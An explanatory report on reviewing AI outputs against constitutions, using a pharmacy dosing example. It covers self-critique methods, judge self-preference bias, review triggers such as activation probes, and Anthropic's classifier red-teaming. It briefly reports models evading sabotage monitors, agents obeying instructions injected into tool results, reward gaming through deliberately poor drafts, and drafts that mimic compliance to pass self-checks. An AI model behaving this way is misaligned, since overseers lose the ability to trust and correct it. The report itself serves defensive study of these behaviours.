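Reflect used 5.0 times as many tokens as prompting alone on the 12-principle constitution. Bell and colleagues compared Reflect with a version of Self-Refine that they adapted to use a constitution, running both on GPT-4.1-mini. Self-Refine is an earlier method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer until it meets a stopping rule. They also added a constitution that requires only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, one the model already followed well.

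| Method | Tokens, 12 principles | Violations | Tokens, honest/helpful/harmless | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the prompt only | 742 | 7.72% | 159 | 0.27% |
| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.45% | 591 | 0.20% |
| Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.84% | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Self-Refine, until it stops | 20,744 | 1.40% | 9,267 | 0.53% |

On the unusual principles, one cycle of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect but used about twice as many tokens. On the familiar ones, it more than doubled the violation rate, from 0.27% to 0.60%. If this test also used 500 prompts, those rates correspond to 4 and 9 violations in 1,500 ratings, a difference that chance could produce.

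There is still a good reason to expect such an effect. Suppose a reviewer rewrites every reply. Let v be the share of replies with a violation, f the share of those that rewriting fixes, and b the share of good replies that rewriting spoils. The violation rate afterwards is

v′ = v(1 − f) + (1 − v)b

Rewriting therefore helps only if f · v is greater than b · (1 − v). If it fixes 80% of bad replies and 7.7% of replies are bad, it can spoil up to 6.7% of the good ones before it does more harm than good. If only 0.27% of replies are bad, that limit falls to about 0.2%.

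This is why line 3 of Reflect uses the self-score as a trigger, one of several that an operator could use. But Bell and colleagues report that the model tends to find violations in its drafts where the judge finds none, so some good replies still go through an unnecessary rewrite.

### Training a model to keep or revise

A follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the scores with a single decision. The model writes a draft, a brief assessment and the word KEEP or REVISE. If it writes REVISE, it then writes a critique and a new reply in the same output. The operator still supplies the constitution in the prompt, but the model has been trained to use one.

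The training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated examples in which GPT-4.1 assessed and revised drafts, with two REVISE examples for every KEEP. The second used reinforcement learning. A judge model compared the revised reply with the draft, and the draft with a reply from the untrained model. Without the second comparison, the model could have earned rewards by writing a poor draft and then improving it. Each training prompt came with a constitution sampled from a pool of 125 principles, and the team reserved 16 others for testing.

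The team trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge their replies. On the reserved principles, the trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons against the same models given only a constitution in the prompt, counting ties as half a win. They won 66.8% to 86.9% against a prompted version of Reflect that also used KEEP and REVISE.

Violations fell less consistently. On the reserved principles, they fell by 2.65 to 5.36 percentage points for four models compared with prompted Reflect, and did not change significantly for the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B. On medical principles, only Tulu-3-8B improved significantly. On financial principles, Tulu-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved, and Qwen3.8-27B became slightly worse.

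The trained version used an average of 2,148 tokens per prompt, compared with 3,487 for the prompted version. This reduction came entirely from shorter input. The trained models wrote more output, 1,424 tokens compared with 805, and output tokens generally require more compute. Their final replies were also twice as long. Length does not explain most of the preference for the trained models' replies, since the win rates changed little when the team restricted the comparison by length. But for Olmo-3-7B, the advantage disappeared among the 62 pairs in which both versions revised and the trained model's reply was not longer than the prompted version's.

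The trained versions of the four models almost always chose to revise, doing so for 91% to 100% of drafts, compared with 21% to 99% for the prompted versions. Qwen3.8-27B revised 21% of drafts when prompted and 100% when trained. The reward may explain this, because a revision that beats the draft earns a reward and can earn a bonus, while KEEP earns neither. The prompts were also difficult, so many drafts may have needed work. When the team counted only cases in which both versions revised, the trained version still won 55% to 83% of comparisons, although the results for the two Olmo models were too uncertain to rule out a tie.

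A REVISE verdict on every draft is nearly useless to an auditor. If the pharmacy's log showed that the assistant had revised all 1,000 of its drafts, the verdicts would not help a pharmacist find the drafts that contained a dangerous dose.

The human check was larger this time, with 162 people. When they compared the trained models' replies with those of models that were only prompted, the judge agreed with the human majority on 90% to 100% of items. The comparison with prompted Reflect was much less clear.

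| Principles tested (number of items) | Human majority preferred the trained version | Judge preferred it | Judge agreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved general principles (28) | 76.8% | 83.9% | 60.7% |
| Finance (15) | 66.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Medicine (18) | 75.0% | 91.7% | 55.6% |

People could also answer that the two replies were similar, so guessing would produce agreement about a third of the time. They also disagreed with each other. In finance, a single rater matched the others' most common answer only 43% of the time. Both the people and the judge favoured the trained version, but the judge favoured it more strongly, so the win rates over prompted Reflect are probably too high.

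Bell and colleagues left a legal test out of their main results because they could not confirm that the judge was reliable on legal questions. The judge gave Qwen3.8-27B a win rate against prompted Reflect of 12.0% with 12 legal principles and 47.3% with all 53. Only Tulu-3-8B won clearly in both versions. Human raters preferred the trained version on legal questions too, but they judged only a small sample. Leaving the test out was reasonable, but it removed the subject in which the method looked weakest.

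### Criminal law as a constitution

The principles in these experiments came from researchers, from people surveyed about AI or from published standards of professional ethics. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) instead used articles of the French penal code. One, Article 226-13, is close to the pharmacy's Principle 5 and punishes people who disclose confidential information entrusted to them through their work.

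Their system first uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the user's message into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. The model under test then answers the message, criticises its answer against the articles for those themes, and rewrites it once. The model rewrites every answer, so the system has no equivalent of KEEP.

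The team tested it on 1,000 adversarial prompts. For comparison, they ran the critique loop from Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues designed to produce training data, four times on each answer. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which replies were harmful.

| Model | Judge | Harmful before review | After four constitutional loops | After one statutory loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
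| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 19.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-5 | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 42.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5 | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

The statutory method did better in every row and took less than half the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it took 44 seconds per prompt, compared with 101 for the constitutional loops. But it was faster because it ran one loop instead of four.

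It is also unclear how much the law itself contributed. The statutory reviewer received articles chosen to match the prompt, while the other method drew its principles at random. The statutory reviewer also had instructions to remove anything that could encourage harm, even in fiction, and to remain polite and empathetic. Handwritten principles, matched to the prompt in the same way and used with the same instructions, might have done just as well. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the model needs the full articles or only the name of the theme.

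The test provides little evidence about needless refusals, because all the prompts were adversarial and there were no ordinary questions for the system to refuse. The judges also gave a separate score meant to take usefulness into account, but in every row of the results it equals 100% minus the share of harmful replies, so it adds no information about whether the safe replies were useful.

The system also has limited coverage. The five themes account for about 80% of the dataset, and the experiment excluded prompts that fitted none of them. A pharmacy would have a similar gap, since none of the themes covers an assistant that gives the wrong dose by mistake.

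### When the writer reviews its own work

In Reflect and *Statutory AI*, the same model writes the draft and reviews it. This is convenient, and the falling violation rates show that a model can find some of its own mistakes. But the reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer. If the pharmacy's model treats 10 ml as the right dose for every four-year-old, it may write that dose and then approve it.

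The Reflect experiments contain a possible example of a related problem. Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 replies that Reflect had revised. With no constitution in its prompt, the trained model averaged 4.60 on the 12 principles, up from 1.68 before training. But when the team used such models inside Reflect, quality could be lower than with an ordinary model. The team suspects that the drafts imitated the form of a good reply and named principles, so they passed the self-evaluation without following the principles. In the pharmacy example, a draft with this fault might read, "Since the right dose depends on her weight, give her 10 ml."

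The team did not test this explanation directly, but it warns that the GPT-4.1 judge probably also favours replies that list the principles. Part of the 4.60 may reflect this preference.

More direct evidence comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 models judge outputs against separate yes-or-no criteria, much as a reviewer applies principles. Two of their tests used criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or whether code passes a unit test, so the correct verdict was known. For a judge J and a writer G, let O(J, G) be the share of G's failures that J wrongly marks as passes. Their measure of self-preference is

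R = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over writers G from other model families

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is as lenient with its own failures as with those of unrelated models. On the coding test, eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78 and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so its high ratio means that its rare errors were unusually concentrated in verdicts on its own failures. On the test of simple instructions, only two ratios were significantly above 1.

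A high ratio can have causes other than a model's bias toward its own style. A model that misinterprets a programming problem may write faulty code and then approve it because of the same misinterpretation. Both causes are equally bad in a reviewer because both lead it to miss the violation.

The effect varied between models in medical chat, where Pombal and colleagues had no certain answers and used the majority vote of five models instead. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, but Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, meaning it judged its own replies more harshly than others'. Criteria about emergency referrals and communication were more prone to self-preference than criteria about accuracy. This is a problem for the pharmacy, whose Principle 4 concerns emergencies. Judging one criterion at a time also produced slightly more self-preference than judging them together, which is a drawback of the rule-by-rule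 review that improved accuracy in *SafePyramid*.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a good model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, and recommends comparing a judge's scores with reference judgements to measure this bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared how the model that wrote each answer ranked it with how other models ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Hiding the writers' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the pharmacy could not solve the problem by sending drafts back to the model that wrote them without saying who the writer was.

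A separate reviewer should help, especially one from another developer. Pombal and colleagues found that many judges were also lenient towards other models from their own family. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A vote would also multiply the cost of each review.

Reflect-Reasoning also provides some indirect evidence. After the first stage of training, Tulu-3-8B won 64.4% of comparisons with prompted Reflect. After the second stage, its win rate rose to 79.7% when the judge was the untrained version of the same model, and to 86.9% when the judge was a separate, stronger model. The separate judge's greater strength may explain the larger gain. None of the three rewriting studies gave the same drafts to both the writer and an independent reviewer of similar ability, which would be the most useful test for an operator choosing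 between the two.

### How far to trust a model's verdict on the rewrite

A model judge can compare thousands of replies under the same instructions, and its errors alone are unlikely to explain large differences between methods, such as Claude Haiku 3.5's fall from 47.3% to 13.3%. The comparison is less reliable if the judge's errors favour one side. A judge that prefers longer replies, or replies that name the principles, would favour rewritten text because rewriting often adds length and mentions of the principles.

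Shared blind spots cause a different error. In the Reflect experiments, GPT-4.1 judged replies from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Any general bias towards its own model family would affect both the draft and the rewrite, so much of it would cancel out. But if both models miss a certain kind of violation, the reviewer leaves it in the reply and the judge doesn't count it. Both measured violation rates would then be too low, and an auditor who used the same judge would miss the same cases.

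The judge, GPT-4.1, disagreed with human raters on 11% to 19% of ratings, but found violations in only 2.0% to 3.5% of its ratings of GPT-4.1-mini's revised replies after Reflect. Because the disagreement is so much larger than the violation rates, those rates are poor estimates of how often the revised replies broke a principle.

Human raters recruited online can tell whether a reply asks for the child's weight, but they may not know whether a stated dose is safe. Bell and colleagues recommend that domain experts check both the replies and the reasoning before real use. The pharmacy would also need to try the reviewer on its own customers' questions, because most of the prompts in these experiments were designed to cause trouble. If ordinary questions rarely lead to a bad draft, a reviewer that helped in the experiments could spoil more replies than it repairs.

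## What sends an output to review

If a model rarely breaks a principle, its operator has good reasons not to review every output. Each review takes time and money, and an unnecessary rewrite can make a good reply worse. A trigger limits both problems by selecting which outputs go to the reviewer. But a violation that the trigger misses reaches the user without a review, so a weak trigger can make the process ineffective even if the reviewer is excellent.

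### Rules, topics and stakes

The pharmacy's trigger is a fixed rule that looks for a number followed by a listed unit such as "ml". It takes almost no computing power to run, and an auditor can rerun it on old drafts. But it misses any dose in a form that its author did not expect. For example, it misses "Give her two teaspoons", which contains none of the listed units, and "Yes, that amount is fine", which approves whatever amount the parent has just suggested without stating it. The rule also escalates harmless sentences such as "The bottle holds 100 ml."

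A topic classifier is a small model that estimates what a text is about. For example, OpenAI uses biology classifiers to select content for its Safety Reasoner. In some cases OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user does not wait for the verdict, but the company can still step in if Safety Reasoner flags the content.

At the pharmacy, a topic classifier for medicines would flag the reply about teaspoons. It would also send most other replies to review, whether good or bad, because most questions to a pharmacy concern medicines. It would miss violations on other subjects. For example, a reply about loyalty points might break Principle 5 by revealing another customer's purchases without mentioning a medicine.

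For AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, the operator can instead trigger review by type of activity. OpenAI monitors every external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves a tool, an escalation rate of 100% for that category. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. Replies that use no tool depend on other safeguards.

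A monitor for agents also has to judge the agent's actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In one part of the set, a tool result contained a malicious instruction, which the agent either followed or refused. On these transcripts, monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, while the best monitors that judged the agent's action reached 0.99. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap likely arises because the malicious text appears in both the harmful and the harmless transcripts, and only the agent's action distinguishes them.

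The trigger can also depend on how much harm a mistake could cause. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers on the internal states of the model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations with serious possible consequences, such as medical or investment advice. With false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best classifier caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Both rates are too low for a monitor that works alone. The classifiers caught many more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, and those rates may be acceptable if a false alarm only leads to a second check.

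Certain words caused the classifier to make errors. It gave a high-stakes rating to a question about leaving through the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and changed the rating when the team deleted "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a serious request. GPT-4o labelled the data and the team removed ambiguous cases, so real conversations would probably be harder to sort.

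Even a perfect stakes classifier would show the pharmacy only where an error would matter most, not whether the assistant had violated a principle. The parent's question is high-stakes whether the assistant answers it well or badly. The classifier also misses violations in conversations that look unimportant.

### Signals from inside the model

McKenzie and colleagues' classifiers are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations. Activations are the long list of numbers the model calculates for each token as it processes text. Because the model already calculates these numbers, a probe adds very little computation. But an operator needs access to the model's internals to use one. A pharmacy that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access and would depend on its supplier.

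Several large developers now use probes. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse when it released GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind that contributed to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The researchers tested their probes on users' prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well probes judge replies.

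Long prompts caused the most striking failures. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed about 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99% of those placed inside very long prompts. Averaging dilutes high scores in a long text. If 20 tokens score 5 and 980 score −2, the average is −1.86, and the text looks harmless. Using the highest score avoids this problem, but a long text then has more chances to cause a false alarm. One probe of that kind wrongly flagged 82% of long, ordinary prompts. The team selected a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary ones.

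A score that a model gives its own output, like the one that starts a revision in Reflect, requires no access to the model's internals. But it takes another call to the model and misses any violation that the model does not recognise or rates too generously. A violation that the model hides would be even harder to catch this way. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade separate monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

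An operator can also escalate the cases a classifier is uncertain about. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the score of their classifier, a probe. The software passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. A system that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and a combined system could outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse.

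Choosing outputs for review by uncertainty misses confident mistakes, and the choice depends on how the operator defines uncertainty. McKenzie and colleagues sent a larger model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median. This worked in their tests because half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. If one output in a thousand breaks a principle, the median output is an ordinary one, and the same method would send the wrong cases to review.

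Disagreement between two models is another sign of uncertainty. The operator runs both and sends an output to review when their verdicts differ. This requires two classifications per output and doesn't catch violations that both models miss. It works best when the models make different kinds of errors.

### User reports and random samples

A user can send a reply to review by reporting it after delivery. The operator needs only a button and a queue, and the user may have information that no classifier has, such as whether the reply described her purchases correctly. But users report only the errors they notice. A customer is likely to notice when a reasonable question is refused, but a parent may not realize that a plausible dose in a reply is dangerous.

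Random sampling gives every output the same chance of review. If the pharmacy reviews 1% of its replies this way, it will find about 1% of the violations, so sampling is a poor way to stop them. It can also be slow to detect a change in risk. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) compared uniform sampling with a hybrid policy that included a trigger. In one comparison, with a budget for labelling 1% of cases, uniform sampling took on average about a hundred times as long to detect a change. In another test, the inputs changed in a harmless way. The hybrid policy then labelled more than 99.9% of the cases that followed, and nothing in its design limited this labelling.

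Reviewing a random sample takes a predictable amount of work. Because the selection does not depend on anyone's idea of what a violation looks like, the sample can include violations that all the other triggers miss, and an auditor can use it to estimate how many there are.

### Constitutional Classifiers++: judging the reply with its prompt

The most detailed public account of a trigger and a reviewer working together is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), which describes the successor to the company's first-generation classifiers. In the older system, the classifier that checked replies did not receive the user's prompt, and testers found attacks that exploited this.

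A classifier that receives only the AI's output can also miss problems in ordinary conversations. Suppose a parent asks, "Can I give my four-year-old 20 ml?" and the AI replies, "Yes, that amount is fine." The reply alone contains nothing to flag. If the classifier also receives the question, it can detect that the AI approved a dose without the child's weight.

The team therefore introduced an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes, one batch of tokens at a time. This used about 50% more computing power than the first generation because a larger model now had to check the reply.

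Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both systems. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate per query was about half that of the older design, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

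### How the probe calculates its score

To reduce the cost, the team added a probe that uses activations from every layer of the guarded model. At token t, the probe calculates a score

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the list of activations and W and b are numbers learned in training. A positive score indicates harm. The function σ converts the score into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95% and −3 about 5%.

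A single token can score highly by accident, and one high score may be enough to stop a reply. During training, the team therefore averaged the scores of the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token scores 12 and the 15 before it each score −4, the average is −3, which still indicates harmless text. A long run of high scores would raise the average. In live use, the system keeps an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

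The training labels posed another problem. Each exchange has one label, y = 1 for harmful or y = 0 for harmless, but the probe has to produce a score throughout the reply. The words "You can give her" might begin a dangerous answer or a correct one. If every token counted equally, training would push the probability for those words towards 50%, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. The team instead used a weighted loss:

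L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

The first-generation classifiers also used BCE as their penalty. The weights w_t add up to 1 and increase steeply with the score, so the positions that look most harmful dominate the total. A temperature setting in the general formula controls how steep the increase is, and the team set it to 1.

Suppose the smoothed scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.7 under equal weights, because the two low early scores hardly count. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. Training therefore allows the probe to treat a harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalises one confident false alarm.

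In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and it worked best with both. It missed fewer attacks than a small external classifier and nearly matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. To illustrate the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a publicly available model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

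### Escalation and the combined score

In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange while the model writes. If its score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the system flags an exchange when the final score is above 0, a threshold invented for this example. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the reply continues. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier still gives −3, the final score is 0.85 and the system stops the reply, even though the classifier rated it harmless. The larger classifier therefore strongly influences the verdict but cannot always override the probe.

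The probe's score is worth keeping because the probe and the larger classifier make different errors. On the earlier attacks, their rankings of the exchanges agreed less than the rankings of two external classifiers did, and their combined score let through fewer attacks than either score alone. The team chose the weights for each combination on the same data it used to report the results, which probably made the combinations look slightly better than they would on new attacks. Equal weights for the probe and the larger classifier worked almost as well as the best ones.

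Anthropic tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers score real traffic without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. The traffic was not labelled, so these figures do not show how many flagged exchanges were real violations or how many violations the system missed.

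| System | Computing cost relative to the first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for this comparison | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
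| Probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system used by far the least compute, but its refusal rate was not the lowest. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first generation in 2025. The rebuilt version in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the probe was added.

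### What the red-teaming measured

Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The resulting rate is 0.005 vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, which doesn't mean that a harmful request has a one-in-200,000 chance of getting through. An attacker might send thousands of queries that fail while developing one method that works. That method counts as a single vulnerability, however many forbidden answers it later produces, and someone who already knows it might succeed in most attempts.

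One discovery is also too little evidence to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If vulnerabilities turned up independently at a constant rate per query, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the measured rates of all three other systems. The team also changed the conditions for the two later systems by raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving participants more information about the scoring. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the low number of discoveries is still encouraging.

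No participant in the bounty programme got sufficiently detailed answers to all the questions from the system with two external classifiers. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

### What a trigger saves

The average cost of checking an output is

C = c_T + e · c_R

where c_T is the cost of running the trigger, c_R is the cost of one review and e is the escalation rate. The trigger runs on everything, so the operator pays its full cost every time.

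Anthropic's system with two external classifiers provides a check on this rule. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. If a review by the second classifier costs 1, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

This result explains the switch to a probe. Even eliminating escalation would have saved only 23% of the compute. A probe reduces c_T almost to zero, so with 5.5% escalation the average falls to about 0.055. Dividing 0.433 by 0.055 gives 7.9, close to the eightfold reduction in the paper.

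The rule fits another of the paper's figures less well. Replacing the original exchange classifier with the newer second-stage classifier reduced the cost by a factor of 3. Adding the first stage should have reduced it by a further factor of 1/0.433, or 2.3, for a total of 6.9, but the reported total was 5.4. Rounding may explain some of the gap. Differences between exchanges may also contribute, because c_R has to be the average cost of reviewing an escalated output. If long conversations are more likely to set off the trigger, that average is higher than the cost of reviewing a typical output.

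Human review can easily become the largest expense. Suppose the trigger costs 0.01 per output, 5% of outputs go to an automatic reviewer at 1 each, and one in a thousand of all outputs goes to a pharmacist at 500 each. Averaged over all outputs, the trigger and automatic reviews cost 0.06 per output, and the pharmacist costs 0.50.

### What a trigger misses

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are violations. The trigger escalates 50,000 outputs, including 800 of the violations, and the reviewer catches 720 of those 800. The trigger's recall is 800/1,000, or 80%, and the reviewer's recall on the escalated violations is 720/800, or 90%. Overall recall is the product:

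0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%

Of the 280 missed violations, the reviewer wrongly passed 80 and never received the other 200. A perfect reviewer would raise overall recall only to 80%. The operator also can't multiply the trigger's recall by a reviewer recall figure from a published test, because the relevant figure is the reviewer's recall on the violations this trigger escalates. Those may be easier to catch than average if the trigger responds mainly to obvious signs.

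A trigger also reduces false alarms. The 50,000 escalated outputs include 49,200 acceptable ones. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of these, it produces 492 false alarms and 720 correct flags, so its precision is 59%. With the same error rates, reviewing all 1,000,000 outputs would have caught 900 violations but produced 9,990 false alarms, for a precision of about 8%.

The product rule applies when the reviewer decides every flagged case. Google DeepMind's two-threshold arrangement needs an extra term, because the software flags the highest-scoring cases without sending them to the language model. If 300 of the 1,000 violations score above the upper threshold and another 500 fall between the thresholds, a language model with 90% recall would catch 450 of those 500. The system would then catch 750 in total, 30 more than if the language model reviewed all 800. However, it would also flag any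 acceptable output that scores above the upper threshold, because the language model doesn't review those cases.

### Moving the threshold

With a lower threshold, the trigger sends more outputs to review and misses fewer violations. The next table extends the example with invented figures. It assumes that the trigger costs 1% as much as a review and that the reviewer always catches 90% of the violations it receives. The last row has no trigger.

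| Outputs reviewed | Violations among them | Violations caught | Overall recall | Cost per output | Extra reviews for each extra violation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 550 | 495 | 49.5% | 0.02 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 800 | 720 | 72% | 0.06 | 178 |
| 200,000 | 950 | 855 | 85.5% | 0.21 | 1,111 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 1.00 | 17,778 |

The first violations take few reviews to find because they have the highest scores. Each further step adds more acceptable outputs and fewer violations. If the pharmacy is willing to do up to 500 reviews to catch one more violation, it should escalate 50,000 outputs rather than 200,000. If it is willing to do up to 5,000 to catch a dangerous dose, it should escalate 200,000.

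Developers make such judgements even when they do not express them in money. Kramár and colleagues chose their probes' thresholds by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never set off the system. A pharmacy whose trigger only starts a second check could reasonably choose a lower ratio.

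### Combining triggers under a cost limit

An operator with several triggers can escalate an output whenever any of them fires. If a keyword rule catches 60% of violations and a probe catches 80%, together they catch between 80% and 100%. They catch 80% if the rule catches nothing that the probe misses, and 92% if their misses are independent. The escalation rate also rises, to at most the sum of the two triggers' separate rates, so a second trigger is most useful when it catches violations that the first one misses.

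A fixed review budget calls for a more selective method. *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua, Baskerville and colleagues, 2025) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to catch as many violations as possible within a budget, as McKenzie and colleagues explain. The lemma ranks cases by the ratio

Λ = P(signals | violation) / P(signals | acceptable)

and selects those with the highest ratios first. Suppose 40% of the pharmacy's violations set off both the keyword rule and the probe, but only 0.5% of acceptable drafts do. The ratio for that combination is 80. If the keyword rule alone fires for 5% of violations and 10% of acceptable drafts, its ratio is 0.5, so the pharmacy should review those drafts only after the more suspicious ones. The difficulty lies in estimating the ratios, which requires a good number of labelled violations, and an operator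 with a well-behaved model may have very few.

Pramod and colleagues express the budget as a limit on false alarms. They look for the monitor and threshold that catch as many harmful transcripts as possible while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. For an agent, they also require the first flag to come between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Without that requirement, flagging an email after the agent has sent it would count as a success. When the harm was spread over many steps, all 17 of their monitor configurations were poor at flagging within that interval.

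Whether a 10% limit is practical depends on who or what does the reviewing. Among the 1,000,000 outputs in the example, the limit would allow up to 99,900 false escalations. A small classifier could process them with little compute, but a pharmacist who spent one minute on each would need 1,665 hours.

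## What a record of a review decision contains

After a reviewer judges an output, the decision record may be the only evidence of what happened. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, defines auditability as the ability to collect and provide the evidence an audit needs. It lists five common parts of a log entry: a timestamp, a source identifier, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity label. Checking a review against a constitution requires more specific fields.

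### The pharmacy's records, filled in

In the pharmacy example, the assistant's first draft gave the parent a dose, the reviewer sent it back, and the rewritten draft passed. Suppose the chain has since added a second trigger, a small classifier that scores every draft from 0 to 1 for the risk of a dosing error. A draft goes to review if it scores 0.30 or more, or if it matches the older rule about numbers and units. The software would then write the two records below, whose values are all invented. They include a hash of the constitution, a short string calculated from its text that changes if even one character of the text changes.

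| Field | Draft with the dose | Rewritten draft | Audit question it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of verdict (UTC) | 7 October 2026, 18:42:07 | 7 October 2026, 18:42:11 | Procedure |
| Request identifier | 58213, draft 1 | 58213, draft 2 | Was a decision recorded? |
| Customer's message | "My daughter is four and has a fever. How much of your children's syrup can I give her?" | Same | Was the decision right? |
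| Output | "You can give her 10 ml every four hours. Offer her plenty to drink." | "How much does she weigh, and what strength is on the label? You can also call our pharmacist on 555 0100." | Was a decision recorded? Was it right? |
| Trigger and score | Unit rule matched "10 ml"; classifier 0.64, threshold 0.30 | Automatic after a rewrite; classifier 0.08 | Procedure |
| Constitution | Version 4, with its hash | Same | Procedure; was the decision right? |
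| Reviewer and settings | Exact model version, instructions version 7, temperature 0, seed 42 | Same | Procedure |
| Verdict | Revise | Pass | Procedure; was the decision right? |
| Principle cited | 2 | None | Was the decision right? |
| Rationale | "Gives a dose, but the parent has stated neither weight nor strength." | "Asks for both missing facts and gives no dose." | Was the decision right? |
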